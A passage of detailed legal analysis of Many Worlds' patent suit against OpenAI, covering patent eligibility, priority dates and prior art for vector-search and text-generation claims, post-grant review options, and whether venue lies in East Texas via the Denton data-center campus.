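Many Worlds' best reply is to argue, as McRO did, that the software isn't automating a human method. The keyword search for "flat tire" misses a page about punctures because computers, unlike people, don't readily see the connection. People also don't find library books by turning text into hundreds of numbers and measuring angles. Many Worlds can also argue that the claim leaves others free to use cosine similarity for anything else, as the rubber patent did with its equation.

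At the second step, Many Worlds would argue that combining neural embeddings with this kind of search was unconventional. Whether it was depends heavily on the date. Word2vec was not released until 2013, two years after the 2011 applications. By October 2024, when the USPTO published the '603 application, OpenAI and others were selling the combination as a product. If the claim can't rely on the 2011 applications, Many Worlds would have almost no argument that the combination was unconventional.

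OpenAI seems to have the stronger position on the claim as paraphrased. *McRO* and *Enfish* each involved a specific technique that the inventors had devised, and IPWatchdog doesn't describe how the '603 patent's neural network differs from any other. That assessment could change if the actual claim specifies how the system trains the network or builds the index.

### Testing a personalization claim

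For the '433 patent, the granted wording is available. Claim 1 is a method with four steps:

- identify a content object to serve as the context
- access values for the user's interest in topics, each inferred from several behaviors
- access values for how relevant phrases in the content object are to a topic
- generate a recommendation based on both sets of values

Suppose a customer is reading a brake manual. The shop's system has inferred from past visits that the customer's interest in brakes is 0.9, and it rates the phrase "brake pads" at 0.8 for the same topic. It recommends a set of pads.

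OpenAI would point out that a good shop assistant does the same thing by remembering what the customer usually buys, glancing at the open page and suggesting the pads. The claim replaces memory and judgment with values but doesn't specify how to infer or combine them. Any recommendation "in accordance with" both sets of values would satisfy it. The claim is hard to distinguish from the television guide in *Broadband iTV*, and analyzing the content as well just means analyzing more information.

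Many Worlds would answer that the second set of values fixes a real fault in collaborative filtering. The helmet that arrived today has no ratings, but the system can connect phrases in its description to topics and so recommend it at once. The claim requires the two kinds of analysis together, which fits the "ordered combination" argument and *BASCOM*. But the method solves only half of the cold-start problem. It can't help Dev, who joined today and hasn't done anything yet, because the interest values must come from several behaviors.

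Claim 17 gives Many Worlds a better argument. It covers a system that learns a user's interests from behavior in one computer system, converts them into a vector that a search engine can run, and uses that vector when the user searches a second system. For example, a bicycle shop's website could learn that a customer is interested in touring, and a manufacturer's parts catalog with no record of that customer could then personalize their search results. Moving a profile to a second system in a form that system can use is a technical problem that a shop assistant doesn't have. The claim also states how the profile affects the search, which is what helped Weisner.

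Claim 1 looks likely to fail. Claim 17 has a fair chance of surviving, although OpenAI could still call the conversion a mathematical step. Infringement of claim 17 would be harder to prove, however, because Many Worlds would have to find two systems and a converted vector in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's public description of Memory mentions rewriting queries in words but does not mention converting a profile into a vector.

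OpenAI will probably ask the judge to treat claim 1 as representative, so that the ruling on it also decides the patent's other 19 claims. Many Worlds can prevent this by giving a real reason to consider a different claim separately, and it has one for claim 17.

### When the judge could decide

A defendant can raise eligibility as early as a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, reads the patents, and decides whether the plaintiff could win on those facts. Fox won this way against Recentive, and the trial judge didn't let Recentive amend its complaint, as Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Refines Section 101 Eligibility of Machine Learning Inventions* describes. OpenAI beat MITII 119 days after the suit began, according to the patent-data company PatSnap.

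The next opportunity is usually summary judgment, when a judge decides without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. By then both sides have exchanged documents, questioned witnesses and paid experts. OpenAI would also have shown its source code to Many Worlds' lawyers and experts. An early ruling against the claims would spare OpenAI most of this and leave Many Worlds with little to bargain with in a settlement.

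*Berkheimer v. HP* (2018) made early rulings harder to get. Steven Berkheimer's patent covered a way of archiving documents without storing the same logo or paragraph many times. The Federal Circuit held that whether an element was "well-understood, routine and conventional" to engineers at the time is a question of fact. Its appearance in an earlier publication doesn't prove that it was, because a technique can be known without being routine. The court still rejected the claims that didn't include Berkheimer's improvement, and sent the ones that arguably did back to the lower court.

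A week later, in *Aatrix v. Green Shades*, the court applied the same reasoning to motions to dismiss. If a complaint plausibly alleges that the claimed combination was unconventional, the judge can't assume otherwise. This is why Many Worlds argued for an inventive concept in its complaint instead of waiting for OpenAI's motion.

However, Many Worlds' allegations have to identify something unconventional in the technology that carries out the abstract idea. In *BSG Tech v. BuySeasons* (2018), which came from Marshall, the claims covered a database that showed people how earlier users had labeled similar items, to encourage consistent labeling. BSG argued that this was unconventional, but the Federal Circuit held that it didn't matter, because the use of past behavior was itself the abstract idea, and an abstract idea can't supply its own inventive concept. OpenAI can make the same argument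 about inferring a customer's interests.

Lawyers generally expect early eligibility motions to succeed less often in Marshall than in California or Delaware. Judge Rodney Gilstrap, who has long heard most of the division's patent cases, issued a standing order in 2019 that requires a defendant to set out its eligibility defense in detail, including the abstract idea it sees in each claim and its reasons for calling the elements conventional. Judges there often prefer to settle the meaning of disputed terms before ruling on eligibility, and "fuzzy network" is an obvious candidate. Under the district's local rules, a pending motion to dismiss doesn't excuse a party from handing over documents, so OpenAI could file a strong motion and still pay for months of discovery while it waits.

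Judges in Marshall do sometimes grant these motions. In 2015, Gilstrap rejected eDekka's patent on storing and labeling information, which ended 168 of the company's lawsuits at once. A plaintiff who gets past the trial judge can still lose on appeal. The Marshall court ruled that patents on depositing checks by phone were eligible, and a jury awarded their owner, the insurer and bank USAA, more than $200 million from PNC Bank. In June 2025, the Federal Circuit held that the patents covered an abstract idea and threw out the award.

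### The patent office and Congress

The USPTO has become friendlier to AI patents than the Federal Circuit. The turning point was *Ex parte Desjardins*, a September 2025 decision by a panel that included the office's director, John Squires. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way to train a model on a new task without making it worse at earlier ones. The office's appeal board had called this an abstract mathematical idea. The panel reversed that ruling, relying on *Enfish*, because the invention improved the model itself. It warned against excluding AI inventions too readily and said the rules on novelty, obviousness and adequate description are better for stopping overbroad patents. The office made the decision precedential in November and told examiners in December to follow it.

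Guidance dated November 28, 2025 concerns inventorship, meaning who counts as the inventor when a person uses AI, so it has no bearing on Flinn and Moneypenny's patents. *The § 101 Reset for 2026* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Venable, wrongly describes it as a new framework for eligibility.

Courts don't have to follow the USPTO's view of eligibility. *In re Rudy* (2020) concerned a method of choosing a fishhook's color by measuring how much light passes through the water. The applicant argued that his claim satisfied the office's guidance, and the Federal Circuit replied that the guidance is not the law. Zuchniarz warned in 2024 that this gap between the office and the courts may lead companies to rely on patents that judges later reject.

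*Desjardins* may not help Many Worlds much even as a persuasive argument, because DeepMind's claims described how to change a model's training so that it kept what it had learned, while the '603 accusation is about searching with a model that already works.

Congress could change the law more directly. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced in May 2025, would replace the judge-made exceptions with a short list in the statute. Mathematical formulas on their own and processes that take place only in a person's mind would stay ineligible. Business and social processes would also be ineligible, unless they couldn't practically work without a machine. Vector search over a large collection would probably pass that test, and claim 17 of the '433 patent might too. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when Tillis,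 its leading Republican supporter, leaves the Senate.

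## Whether the claims were new, and from what date

Whether Many Worlds' claims were new depends on each claim's priority date, because only prior art from before that date, such as publications, products and earlier patents, counts against it. According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds traces the patents to applications filed as early as March 29, 2011. But the USPTO published the '388 and '603 applications in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. The difference matters because by 2024 several companies sold search that compared neural embeddings, which had been a subject for researchers in 2011.

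### How a 2024 application can have a 2011 date

An inventor can start with a provisional application, which the USPTO doesn't examine and which expires after twelve months. A regular application filed within that time can use the provisional's date. Before the regular application issues as a patent, the inventor can file a continuation, which has the same description but new claims and can keep the original date. A continuation can have a continuation of its own, so the inventor can keep adding applications to the family as long as one of them is pending.

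*Iterative attention-based neural network training and processing* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2025), a patent outside this suit, lists a chain of earlier applications. Flinn and Moneypenny filed its application in December 2024. It relies on one from August 2024, which relies on others from January 2023, October 2019 and January 2016. They filed the January 2023 application only weeks before its parent issued as a patent, after which it would have been too late to rely on the parent.

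An inventor can spend those years watching what competitors sell and writing claims to cover it. *Kingsdown* allows this, but the original description limits what the new claims can cover. Someone who described a bicycle lamp with a darkness sensor in 2011 can claim that lamp in 2024 and keep the 2011 date, but can't do the same for a lamp with an added sensor for the rider's heartbeat. Adding new text makes the filing a continuation-in-part, and any claim that needs the new text takes the date of the addition.

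The public records give these dates for the five patents:

| Patent | Filed | Published | Issued | Expected expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| '742 | October 7, 2011 | October 4, 2012 | March 18, 2014 | October 2031 |
| '433 | Not established | Not established | September 23, 2014 | Late 2031 to August 2032 |
| '202 | August 27, 2016 | December 15, 2016 | June 30, 2020 | Late 2031 to August 2032, plus any extension |
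| '603 | Probably mid-2024 | October 31, 2024 | May 13, 2025 | Late 2031 to August 2032 |
| '388 | Probably mid-2024 | October 24, 2024 | May 20, 2025 | Late 2031 to August 2032 |

The mid-2024 dates are estimates. The USPTO usually publishes a continuation of an old application about four months after it arrives.

The '742 application relies on three provisional applications. Flinn and Moneypenny filed the first, about finding experts, on March 29, 2011; the second, about an "adaptive learning layer", on June 12; and the third, about serendipitous recommendations, on August 1. The '742 application's text misprints the first filing's year as 2010. The USPTO lists it as 2011, and a provisional filed in March 2010 would have expired before October 2011.

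The links between 2011 and the three later patents are harder to trace. Trea lists ManyWorlds applications for recommender systems published in February 2021 and May 2023. These could link the '202 patent to the 2024 filings, but the site doesn't show which application relies on which. If a link is missing, the later patents would lose their 2011 date.

A patent normally expires 20 years after the earliest regular application in its chain, not counting provisional applications. If every chain begins with one of the three provisionals, the first regular application came no later than August 1, 2012. The '202 patent may last some months longer because the USPTO took almost four years to grant it, and the law extends a patent's term for some delays beyond three years.

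Losing the 2011 date wouldn't make the '603 or '388 patent last longer. A patent's 20-year term runs from the earliest regular application it names, even if that application doesn't support the patent's claims. Many Worlds could therefore end up with a 2024 date for novelty and a 2031 expiry.

### Novelty, obviousness and written description

A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier publication or product contains every element, arranged as the claim requires. If the elements are spread over several sources, the claim can still be invalid for obviousness. The Supreme Court held in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) that combining familiar parts is likely to be obvious when it produces only predictable results. A challenger must also explain why an engineer at the time would have combined the parts.

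The description must also show that the inventors had invented what they claim. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the patent covered ways of treating disease by reducing the activity of a protein that switches genes on. The inventors had discovered the protein's role and suggested three kinds of molecule that might block it, but described little that would do so. A jury awarded Ariad about $65 million, but the Federal Circuit ruled the claims invalid because the description didn't show that the inventors possessed the invention when they applied.

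*Ariad* also held that a description must do more than make the claimed invention obvious. If the 2011 text only hints at a vector search, a vector search claim written years later may not be entitled to that text's date. But once the text was public, the same hint could help make the later claim obvious.

The court had applied the description rule to a priority date in *PowerOasis v. T-Mobile* (2008). PowerOasis's 1997 application described a vending machine that sold network access to travelers and had a customer interface on the machine. Its later claims were broad enough to cover an interface on the customer's own laptop, which is how T-Mobile's Wi-Fi hotspots worked. The court found that the 1997 application did not describe an interface on the laptop, so it gave the claims a priority date in 2000. The network that T-Mobile later bought was already running by then, which made the claims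 invalid.

The '603 and '388 claims could also fail, perhaps more quickly. If the patents are true continuations, their descriptions match the 2011 text. A claim that the 2011 text doesn't support would then also lack support in its own patent, and OpenAI could defeat it without prior art. The claim would survive with a later date only if Flinn and Moneypenny added supporting text in a later application.

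### What the 2011 application says about vectors

The '742 application is the best available evidence of what the inventors had described by October 2011. It contains something close to each part of the '603 accusation:

| '603 accusation, as reported | Closest passage in the 2011 application | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content in a space with many dimensions | Each topic can be a dimension, and the system can calculate distances between objects | Little, if labeled topics count |
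| Neural networks produce the vectors | Neural techniques can match the contents of documents to create topics or relationship values | A network that turns a text directly into a vector |
| The query becomes a vector in the same space | A user can weight the topics in which they need expertise, and the system compares those weights with people's expertise | A typed query turned into a vector |
| Cosine similarity between query and content | Cosine similarity can compare folders, or two users' interests | The same comparison between a query and a document |
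| The highest scores win | The system delivers the highest-ranked items, up to a maximum | Nothing |

The query is the hardest element for Many Worlds. Flinn and Moneypenny describe a search term as a word or phrase "to be matched against documents", which sounds like a keyword search. The weighted list of topics is closer to a vector query. For example, a shop manager who needs someone who knows a lot about brakes and a little about wheels might enter 0.9 and 0.3, and the system compares those numbers with each employee's expertise in the same topics. This is effectively a vector query, though the application doesn't call it one, and the application allows people to count as content objects.

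But the manager chose the numbers, whereas the '603 accusation requires software to derive them from the query with a neural network. The application mentions neural networks only as one of several techniques for matching the contents of documents. Many Worlds could argue that the matching produces relationship values, that those values make up a document's vector, and that an engineer would have treated a query the same way.

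That argument pieces the claim together from passages about different tasks. In *Novozymes v. DuPont* (2013), an inventor's application mentioned every feature of a claimed enzyme separately but never described an enzyme that combined them. The Federal Circuit held the claim invalid and refused to let the inventor work backward from the claim to pick out matching features in the application. The '603 claim has the same weakness if its wording resembles IPWatchdog's paraphrase and the patent's description resembles the '742 application's. The June 2011 provisional or a later application could contain a fuller description.

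### If the '603 claim keeps its 2011 date

OpenAI would then need older prior art, and plenty exists. Salton, Wong and Yang, in *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing* (1975), represented documents and queries as lists of word weights and measured how similar they were. These lists are vectors for both the query and the content, and Salton's group used cosine similarity. The method doesn't use a neural network, and it can't match "flat tire" with "puncture" because each word has its own dimension.

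Latent semantic indexing largely solved that problem. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues compressed a large table of words and documents into about 100 dimensions, so that words used in similar documents ended up close together. They placed a user's query in the same space, as if it were a short document, and returned the nearest documents by cosine similarity. Only the neural network is missing, since the compression uses ordinary matrix algebra.

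*Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) describes a network trained to reduce a news story's word counts to ten numbers. Working with about 800,000 stories, Hinton and Salakhutdinov took one story as a query and retrieved others by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. The network found related stories more reliably than latent semantic analysis did.

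Hinton and Salakhutdinov's paper contains nearly everything in the '603 accusation and appeared almost five years before the first provisional. The missing element is a question typed by a user, because the paper used whole news stories as queries. But Deerwester and colleagues had already shown how to treat a typed question as a short document, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov presented their network as a better way to do the same task. An engineer in 2011 therefore had a clear reason to combine the two methods.

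Many Worlds could reply that a network trained on full stories might have handled a five-word question badly, so an engineer wouldn't have expected the combination to work. It could also rely on elements that IPWatchdog's paraphrase leaves out. But on the elements reported, OpenAI has a strong case that the combination was obvious. Under *Berkheimer*, obviousness alone wouldn't make the combination conventional for eligibility purposes.

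Other sources add less. *System and Method for a Vector-Space Search Engine*, a patent application published in 2011, concerns searching large document collections efficiently. It could count from its US filing date, which might be earlier than the provisionals. *Documents as geometric objects* (Nielsen, 2011), a blog post published on July 7, 2011, explains how search engines rank documents. It came after the first two provisionals and before the third, so whether it counts depends on which provisional supports the claim. OpenAI hardly needs the post, because the vector method is decades older.

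### If the '603 claim has a later date

If the claims date from 2024, OpenAI could use its own earlier products as prior art. In January 2022, it began selling embeddings to developers and explained how to rank documents against a query by cosine similarity. The Supreme Court stated the general rule in *Peters v. Active Manufacturing* (1889): "That which infringes, if later, would anticipate, if earlier." So if File Search infringes the claim, an earlier product that worked the same way makes the claim invalid.

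Many Worlds must read the claim the same way when it argues for the 2011 date and when it argues that the claim was new. To keep the 2011 date, it needs a reading broad enough that labeled topics and hand-weighted lists count as embeddings, but that reading also brings the claim closer to the work by Salton and Deerwester. If it instead says that the claim requires modern neural embeddings of a typed query, the claim is further from the older work but also from Many Worlds' own 2011 text.

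### Tunable randomness and the '388 patent

The 2011 application describes two kinds of randomness, one of which affects what the system recommends. Flinn and Moneypenny imagined a person's interests as a landscape, with the system's best guess at a peak. A "serendipity function" occasionally jumps to another point, and the user can adjust the jump's direction, distance and probability. Flinn and Moneypenny patented controls that let users choose a level of serendipity in *Serendipitous recommendations system and method* (2014).

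The other kind affects wording. To explain a recommendation, the system fills a template with phrases it picks at random from lists. The explanation might open with "I noticed that", "I realized that" or no such phrase. The system tracks how the reader responds and makes successful phrases more likely in future.

The '388 accusation requires a user's setting to control the random choice of words. In the application, users set the randomness of recommendations, while the system adjusts the randomness of phrases by itself. Many Worlds can point to a sentence that allows for other "recommendation tuning controls", but it doesn't mention wording.

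The application better supports the rest of the accusation. Some phrases depend on earlier ones. For example, a closing suggestion appears only if the explanation contains no caveat, and "this book" becomes "it" after its first use. The theme can also come from a vector. If the system recommends a manual because the manual's topic values match the customer's, the explanation can name the matching topic. But the application doesn't describe a single system in which a user's setting controls how randomly the software writes, and that omission could be fatal under *Novozymes*.

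OpenAI's older prior art for this claim is more scattered than its prior art for the '603 claim. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon generated sentences by choosing each word with a probability that depended on the word before. In *Stochastic Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2000), Oh and Rudnicky built a travel-booking system that wrote its replies one word at a time from statistics on how travel agents spoke. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski had used a temperature to control randomness in a neural network in 1985, but their network didn't write text. None of the three works describes retrieving a document and taking its theme from a vector.

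*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the closest early neural text generator, but it may have come too late to count against the claims. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton presented the paper at a conference that opened on June 28, 2011, three months after the first provisional application. Their network wrote one character at a time, choosing each according to probabilities based on the text so far. It did not use a retrieved document or let a user set the randomness, and a judge might not regard a single character as a syntactical element.

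| Date the '388 claim receives | Does the June 2011 paper count? | Do OpenAI's products from 2020 to 2023 count? |
|---|---|---|
| March 29 or June 12, 2011 | No | No |
| August 1 or October 7, 2011 | Yes, unless the inventors prove that they invented first | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The exception in the second row comes from the law for applications filed before March 16, 2013. If a publication was no more than a year older than their application, inventors could overcome it by proving, for example with dated notebooks, that they had made the invention first.

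The August date is plausible for anything that relies on user-controlled randomness, because the third provisional covers serendipity. But the paper would help OpenAI only in combination with something else. Products from the 2020s would help much more. OpenAI let developers set the temperature of GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2023 it was publishing sample code that used embeddings to find passages and gave them to a model to write an answer. The '388 claim therefore looks easier to attack for its description than for its novelty in 2011, while the reverse is true of the '603 claim.

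### Prior art against the three older patents

The '742 patent's 2011 date looks secure, at least for its claims as filed, because the October 2011 application contains the fuzzy network, the neighborhood and the inferences from behavior. Some of the most relevant prior art is the inventors' own. Inventors can't patent what they published more than a year before applying, or an obvious variation on it.

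Patent Leaderboard dates ManyWorlds' *Adaptive fuzzy network system and method* to April 28, 2009, and GoodIP, a patent-data site, lists a 2007 publication under the same title. A third document, *Influence-based Social Network Advertising* (2009), describes a recommendation system that can use a fuzzy content network. Together these documents describe the network and the recommendations, so the contextual neighborhood is likely the new part of the claims.

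OpenAI could cite a 2010 patent by Fernandez, Macbeth and colleagues, *Activity-centric domain scoping*, for the neighborhood. It describes a system that automatically narrows a search to suit the user's activity and can also use that information to rank the results. If a mechanic is writing a repair estimate, for instance, the system might search only parts and prices. But the boundary depends on the activity, not on how closely items are related, and the patent's summary doesn't mention a fuzzy network. OpenAI would have to explain why an engineer would have combined this kind of search with a fuzzy network.

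The '433 patent's first claim combines a user's interests with an analysis of content, which recommenders already did in the 1990s. *Fab: Content-Based, Collaborative Recommendation* (Balabanović and Shoham, 1997) describes one such system. Fab learned each reader's interests from ratings and stored them as a profile of weighted words. It recommended web pages that matched this profile, along with pages that readers with similar profiles had liked. Matching by content let Fab recommend pages that no one had rated yet, which solved the new-item half of the cold-start problem.

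Unlike the '433 claim, Fab didn't start from a document the reader had open, and it weighted words, not phrases and their relevance to topics. *Method and apparatus for item recommendation using automated collaborative filtering* also describes content-based filters. It warns that they work badly for music, photographs and video, because a person would have to enter the attributes by hand. The warning hardly applies to text, so it gives Many Worlds little help.

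Claim 17, which covers carrying a user's profile from one computer system to another, is harder to find in earlier work. *Integrated search and information discovery system* (Emerick, 2003) described searching many services and data stores at once. That matches the multiple systems, but OpenAI would need another source for a profile that the software learns in one system and converts into a vector for the other. Claim 17 therefore looks like the stronger of the two claims on novelty as well as eligibility.

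The dilemma over dates also applies to the '202 patent, but more narrowly. For its 2016 application, Many Worlds could rely on the 2011 passages about templates, in which the system names topics that interest the reader. But GoodIP also lists a 2008 publication of the inventors' *Adaptive recommendation explanations*, and the later patent of that name describes a syntactical structure and phrases chosen according to behavior. If Many Worlds relies on templates to show that it had the '202 invention in 2011, OpenAI can reply that the inventors had published the templates three years earlier. The remaining difference would be the separate analysis of the relevance of parts of a text.

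### The thirteen-year delay

OpenAI could also argue that the inventors waited too long to claim vector search and tunable text. Under a doctrine called prosecution laches, a judge can refuse to enforce a patent if its owner delayed unreasonably at the USPTO and the delay harmed the accused company. In *Symbol Technologies v. Lemelson* (2005), the Federal Circuit upheld such a ruling against bar-code scanning patents that had spent 18 to 39 years at the USPTO.

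Patents on applications filed before June 1995 ran for 17 years from issue, so delay could make them more valuable. For applications filed since then, the term runs from the first regular filing, so delay shortens the time a patent is in force. The '603 patent will be in force for only about six or seven years, which makes it harder to accuse the inventors of delaying to gain an advantage.

*Sonos v. Google* (2025) involved a similar delay. Sonos, a maker of wireless speakers, filed patent applications in 2019 that relied on a provisional application from 2006. The claims covered saving overlapping groups of speakers, a feature Google already sold. A jury awarded Sonos $32.5 million, but the trial judge refused to enforce the patents because Sonos had waited 13 years. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in August 2025 because Google hadn't proved that it invested in the feature during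 the delay.

OpenAI could probably fill that gap in the evidence. It was founded in December 2015, so everything it spent on text generation and embeddings before 2024 fell within the delay. It would still have to show that the delay was unreasonable. Many Worlds can answer that the USPTO published the two inventors' description in October 2012, before OpenAI existed, and that they kept filing applications and receiving patents throughout. This defense is worth raising, but OpenAI has better ones.

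### Where OpenAI could challenge the patents

OpenAI can argue invalidity in the lawsuit itself, and the USPTO offers three procedures for reconsidering a patent that it has already granted.

| Route | Grounds | Standard of proof | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in Marshall | All | Clear and convincing evidence | Set by the judge |
| Inter partes review | Novelty and obviousness, from patents and printed publications | More likely than not | One year after OpenAI receives formal service of the complaint |
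| Post-grant review | Nearly all | More likely than not | Nine months after the patent issues |
| Ex parte reexamination | Mainly novelty and obviousness, from patents and printed publications | More likely than not | None while the patent is enforceable |

The standard of proof is highest at trial. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a patent, even if the examiner never saw the prior art, though a jury may give new evidence more weight. OpenAI can combine all its arguments only at trial, including written description, laches and the history of its own products.

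Post-grant review of the '603 and '388 patents is no longer possible because the deadlines passed in February 2026, six months before Many Worlds sued. It would have suited these patents well, if either had a claim dated after March 15, 2013, because it allows a challenge to a patent's description.

#### Inter partes review

In an inter partes review, administrative judges at the USPTO decide whether the claims are valid, usually within 18 months of the request. OpenAI's deadline to request one falls between the end of August and the end of November 2027, depending on when Many Worlds served the complaint. OpenAI can't argue that a claim lacks written description, but it can argue that the claim isn't entitled to its 2011 date and then rely on later publications. The USPTO will consider a review only if OpenAI is reasonably likely to invalidate at least one claim.

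Even then, the USPTO can refuse to begin a review, and it became much more willing to do so in 2025. In March, it told patent owners that they could object on the basis of "settled expectations", including how long a patent had been in force. It issued the first refusals on this ground in June. Six years in force became the rough threshold, though not a fixed rule. In October, John Squires, the office's director, took over deciding whether to begin each review.

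The '742 and '433 patents are about 12 years old, and the '202 patent turned six on June 30, 2026, two months before the suit. OpenAI would need a special reason to get any of these three reviewed, such as evidence that the examiner made a serious mistake. The '603 and '388 patents, for which the priority date matters most, are less than two years old, so an objection based on age should have little force.

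The USPTO proposed stricter rules for patent reviews in October 2025. A company seeking review would have to give up all its novelty and obviousness arguments in court. The office would also refuse a review if a trial was likely to decide those questions first, which could well happen in Marshall, where patent cases often reach trial in about two years. If those rules apply when OpenAI files for review, it would have to choose between the review's easier standard of proof and the right to show a jury its own earlier products.

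Without such a rule, OpenAI would give up fewer arguments. A company that loses a review can't make in court any argument that it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review. But the Federal Circuit held in *Ingenico v. IOENGINE* (2025) that such a company can still rely on earlier products in court, because a review considers only documents.

In the year to September 2024, the USPTO agreed to begin about two-thirds of the reviews companies requested. The rate fell sharply in 2025 under the new policies, so the older figure is a poor guide to OpenAI's chances of getting a review.

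#### Reexamination

Reexamination is the easiest procedure to start. Anyone can ask for one, and the USPTO has historically granted more than 90% of requests, because a request only has to raise a substantial new question about the patent. But OpenAI would have almost no role after filing the request. The examiner would deal with the patent's owner, who could narrow the claims to save them.

Narrower claims could still help OpenAI, because if Many Worlds changed the substance of a claim, it generally couldn't collect damages for infringement that occurred before the change. Even if OpenAI lost a reexamination, it could still use the same prior art at trial.

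A reexamination can undo a damages award even after a verdict. In *Fresenius v. Baxter* (2013), a dispute over dialysis machines, Baxter had won damages in court, and the Federal Circuit had already upheld the patent's validity. The USPTO then canceled the claims in a reexamination while the parties were still litigating the amount. The Federal Circuit held that the cancellation ended Baxter's case and that Baxter could collect nothing.

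## Whether the case can be heard in East Texas

OpenAI may be able to defend the case in a different court, because federal law limits the districts, or venues, where a patent owner can sue. A rule dating from 1897 allows a suit where the company being sued resides, or where it has committed acts of infringement and has "a regular and established place of business".

### The patent venue rule

Most other civil suits follow a looser rule. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas kept an antitrust suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Apple and OpenAI, although it saw "at best minimal connections" to Fort Worth. One of the plaintiffs' best points was that OpenAI offers ChatGPT nationwide, which would not be enough in a patent case.

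Until 2017, courts defined a company's residence loosely in patent cases. By 2015, more than 40% of the country's new patent suits were in the Eastern District of Texas. In *TC Heartland v. Kraft* (2017), the Supreme Court narrowed the definition, holding that a US corporation resides only in the state where it is incorporated. OpenAI OpCo is a Delaware company, according to Ex Parte's *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC*. It is a limited liability company rather than a corporation, and the Court left open how the rule applies to those. But the main alternative test is a company's principal place of business, which for OpenAI is San Francisco, so it does not reside in Texas under either test.

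Many Worlds therefore has to rely on the second part of the rule. It should have little trouble alleging acts of infringement in the district, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions there as it does elsewhere. The place of business is harder. *In re Cray* (2017) concerned a supercomputer maker with a salesman who worked from home in East Texas. The Federal Circuit held that the salesman's home was not Cray's place of business, and set out three requirements:

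- There must be a physical place in the district.
- The business there must be regular and established, not occasional or temporary.
- The place must be the defendant's, not just an employee's.

### Who owns and runs the Denton campus

Many Worlds says that OpenAI's place of business is an AI data-center campus in Denton County. The campus is far from Marshall, but both are in the Eastern District, as the rule requires. According to IPWatchdog, the complaint alleges that the campus has about 394 megawatts of computing capacity and that more than 16,000 graphics processors there were running OpenAI's work by the end of 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI has exclusive use of dedicated capacity under contracts worth a total of about $22.4 billion.

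OpenAI is connected to the Denton site through three other parties. The city of Denton agreed to lease about 79 acres to Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that has moved into AI data centers, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Core Scientific provides space and electricity to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers, says in its profile *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) that CoreWeave owns the chips and OpenAI is the "likely" user. Core Scientific has also told a court in a separate patent suit that the equipment belongs to CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg Government's *Core Scientific Points to CoreWeave in Patent Suit (Correct)* (2026).

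The complaint's figure of 394 megawatts may include cooling, since Core Scientific puts the power available to the computers at about 260 megawatts. The complaint's processor count matches a report by the news site The Information, which was based on CoreWeave's internal messages and is summarized in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). That count was out of date by the time Many Worlds sued. Epoch AI estimates that the campus's computing power roughly quadrupled between December 2025 and July 2026.

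The $22.4 billion covers more than Denton. CoreWeave (2025) gave it as the combined maximum value of three agreements with OpenAI ($11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion) and did not name a site. OpenAI may also use CoreWeave's chips in Dalton, Georgia, though Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) marks that as speculative.

The allegation of exclusive use has better support. The *Master Services Agreement* that CoreWeave signed with OpenAI OpCo in May 2025 defines reserved capacity as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute". However, a right to a certain amount of computing doesn't necessarily include a particular room. The published text doesn't mention Denton, though it leaves the details to separate order forms, which might name a site. The same companies also signed an agreement in March 2025, according to a loan document on Boardroom Alpha, so other terms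 may govern the Denton capacity.

### What *In re Google* requires

The most important precedent also came from Marshall. In *Seven Networks v. Google* (2018), Judge Gilstrap held that Google had a place of business in East Texas because it kept servers in local internet providers' data centers to store popular content close to users. There were only twelve of these servers, in Tyler, Sherman and Texarkana, according to *On the AI Edge of § 1400(b)* (Okano and Li, 2026). The Federal Circuit declined to intervene in October 2018, and within months plaintiffs had sued Google 34 more times on the same theory.

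The Federal Circuit changed course in *In re Google LLC* (2020), a suit by another patent owner over the same servers. It agreed with Gilstrap that a server rack can be a "place", comparing it to a table at a flea market. But it held that an employee or agent of the defendant must regularly conduct the defendant's business there in person. The court based this requirement on a rule for delivering legal papers, which Congress passed together with the venue rule and which depends on someone being there to receive them.

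Google had no employees at the servers, so the question was whether the internet providers were its agents. The providers connected the servers to the network, a service that Google bought. They also installed the servers, a one-time job for each machine, and did basic maintenance when Google asked, such as tightening screws and switching the power off and on. The court called maintenance "ancillary" to a company's real business of producing, storing and supplying what it offers to customers.

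### Three possible arrangements at Denton

#### OpenAI has staff on site

If OpenAI's engineers work at the Denton campus every week, Many Worlds has a good argument that the case can be heard in East Texas. It would still have to show that some part of the campus is OpenAI's place, but OpenAI doesn't need to own or lease the space. Control over a locked room might be enough. Okano and Li consider the question unsettled when a company takes over whole rooms or floors of someone else's data center.

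Occasional visits to inspect the hardware probably wouldn't count, and neither would employees who live nearby but work from home. In *Zilkr v. RingCentral* (2022), RingCentral had about two dozen remote employees in the district and kept its servers in a local data center, but a federal court in Dallas found venue improper because no RingCentral employees worked at the data center.

No public document places OpenAI staff at Denton. The May 2025 agreement makes CoreWeave responsible for supplying the personnel.

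#### A contractor runs the servers under OpenAI's direction

CoreWeave's technicians could count if they are OpenAI's agents. An agent agrees to act on another's behalf and under its control, and the Federal Circuit put particular weight on the power to give instructions during the work. For example, a bicycle shop's owner can direct the mechanic throughout a repair, while a customer who asks for new brakes is just buying a service.

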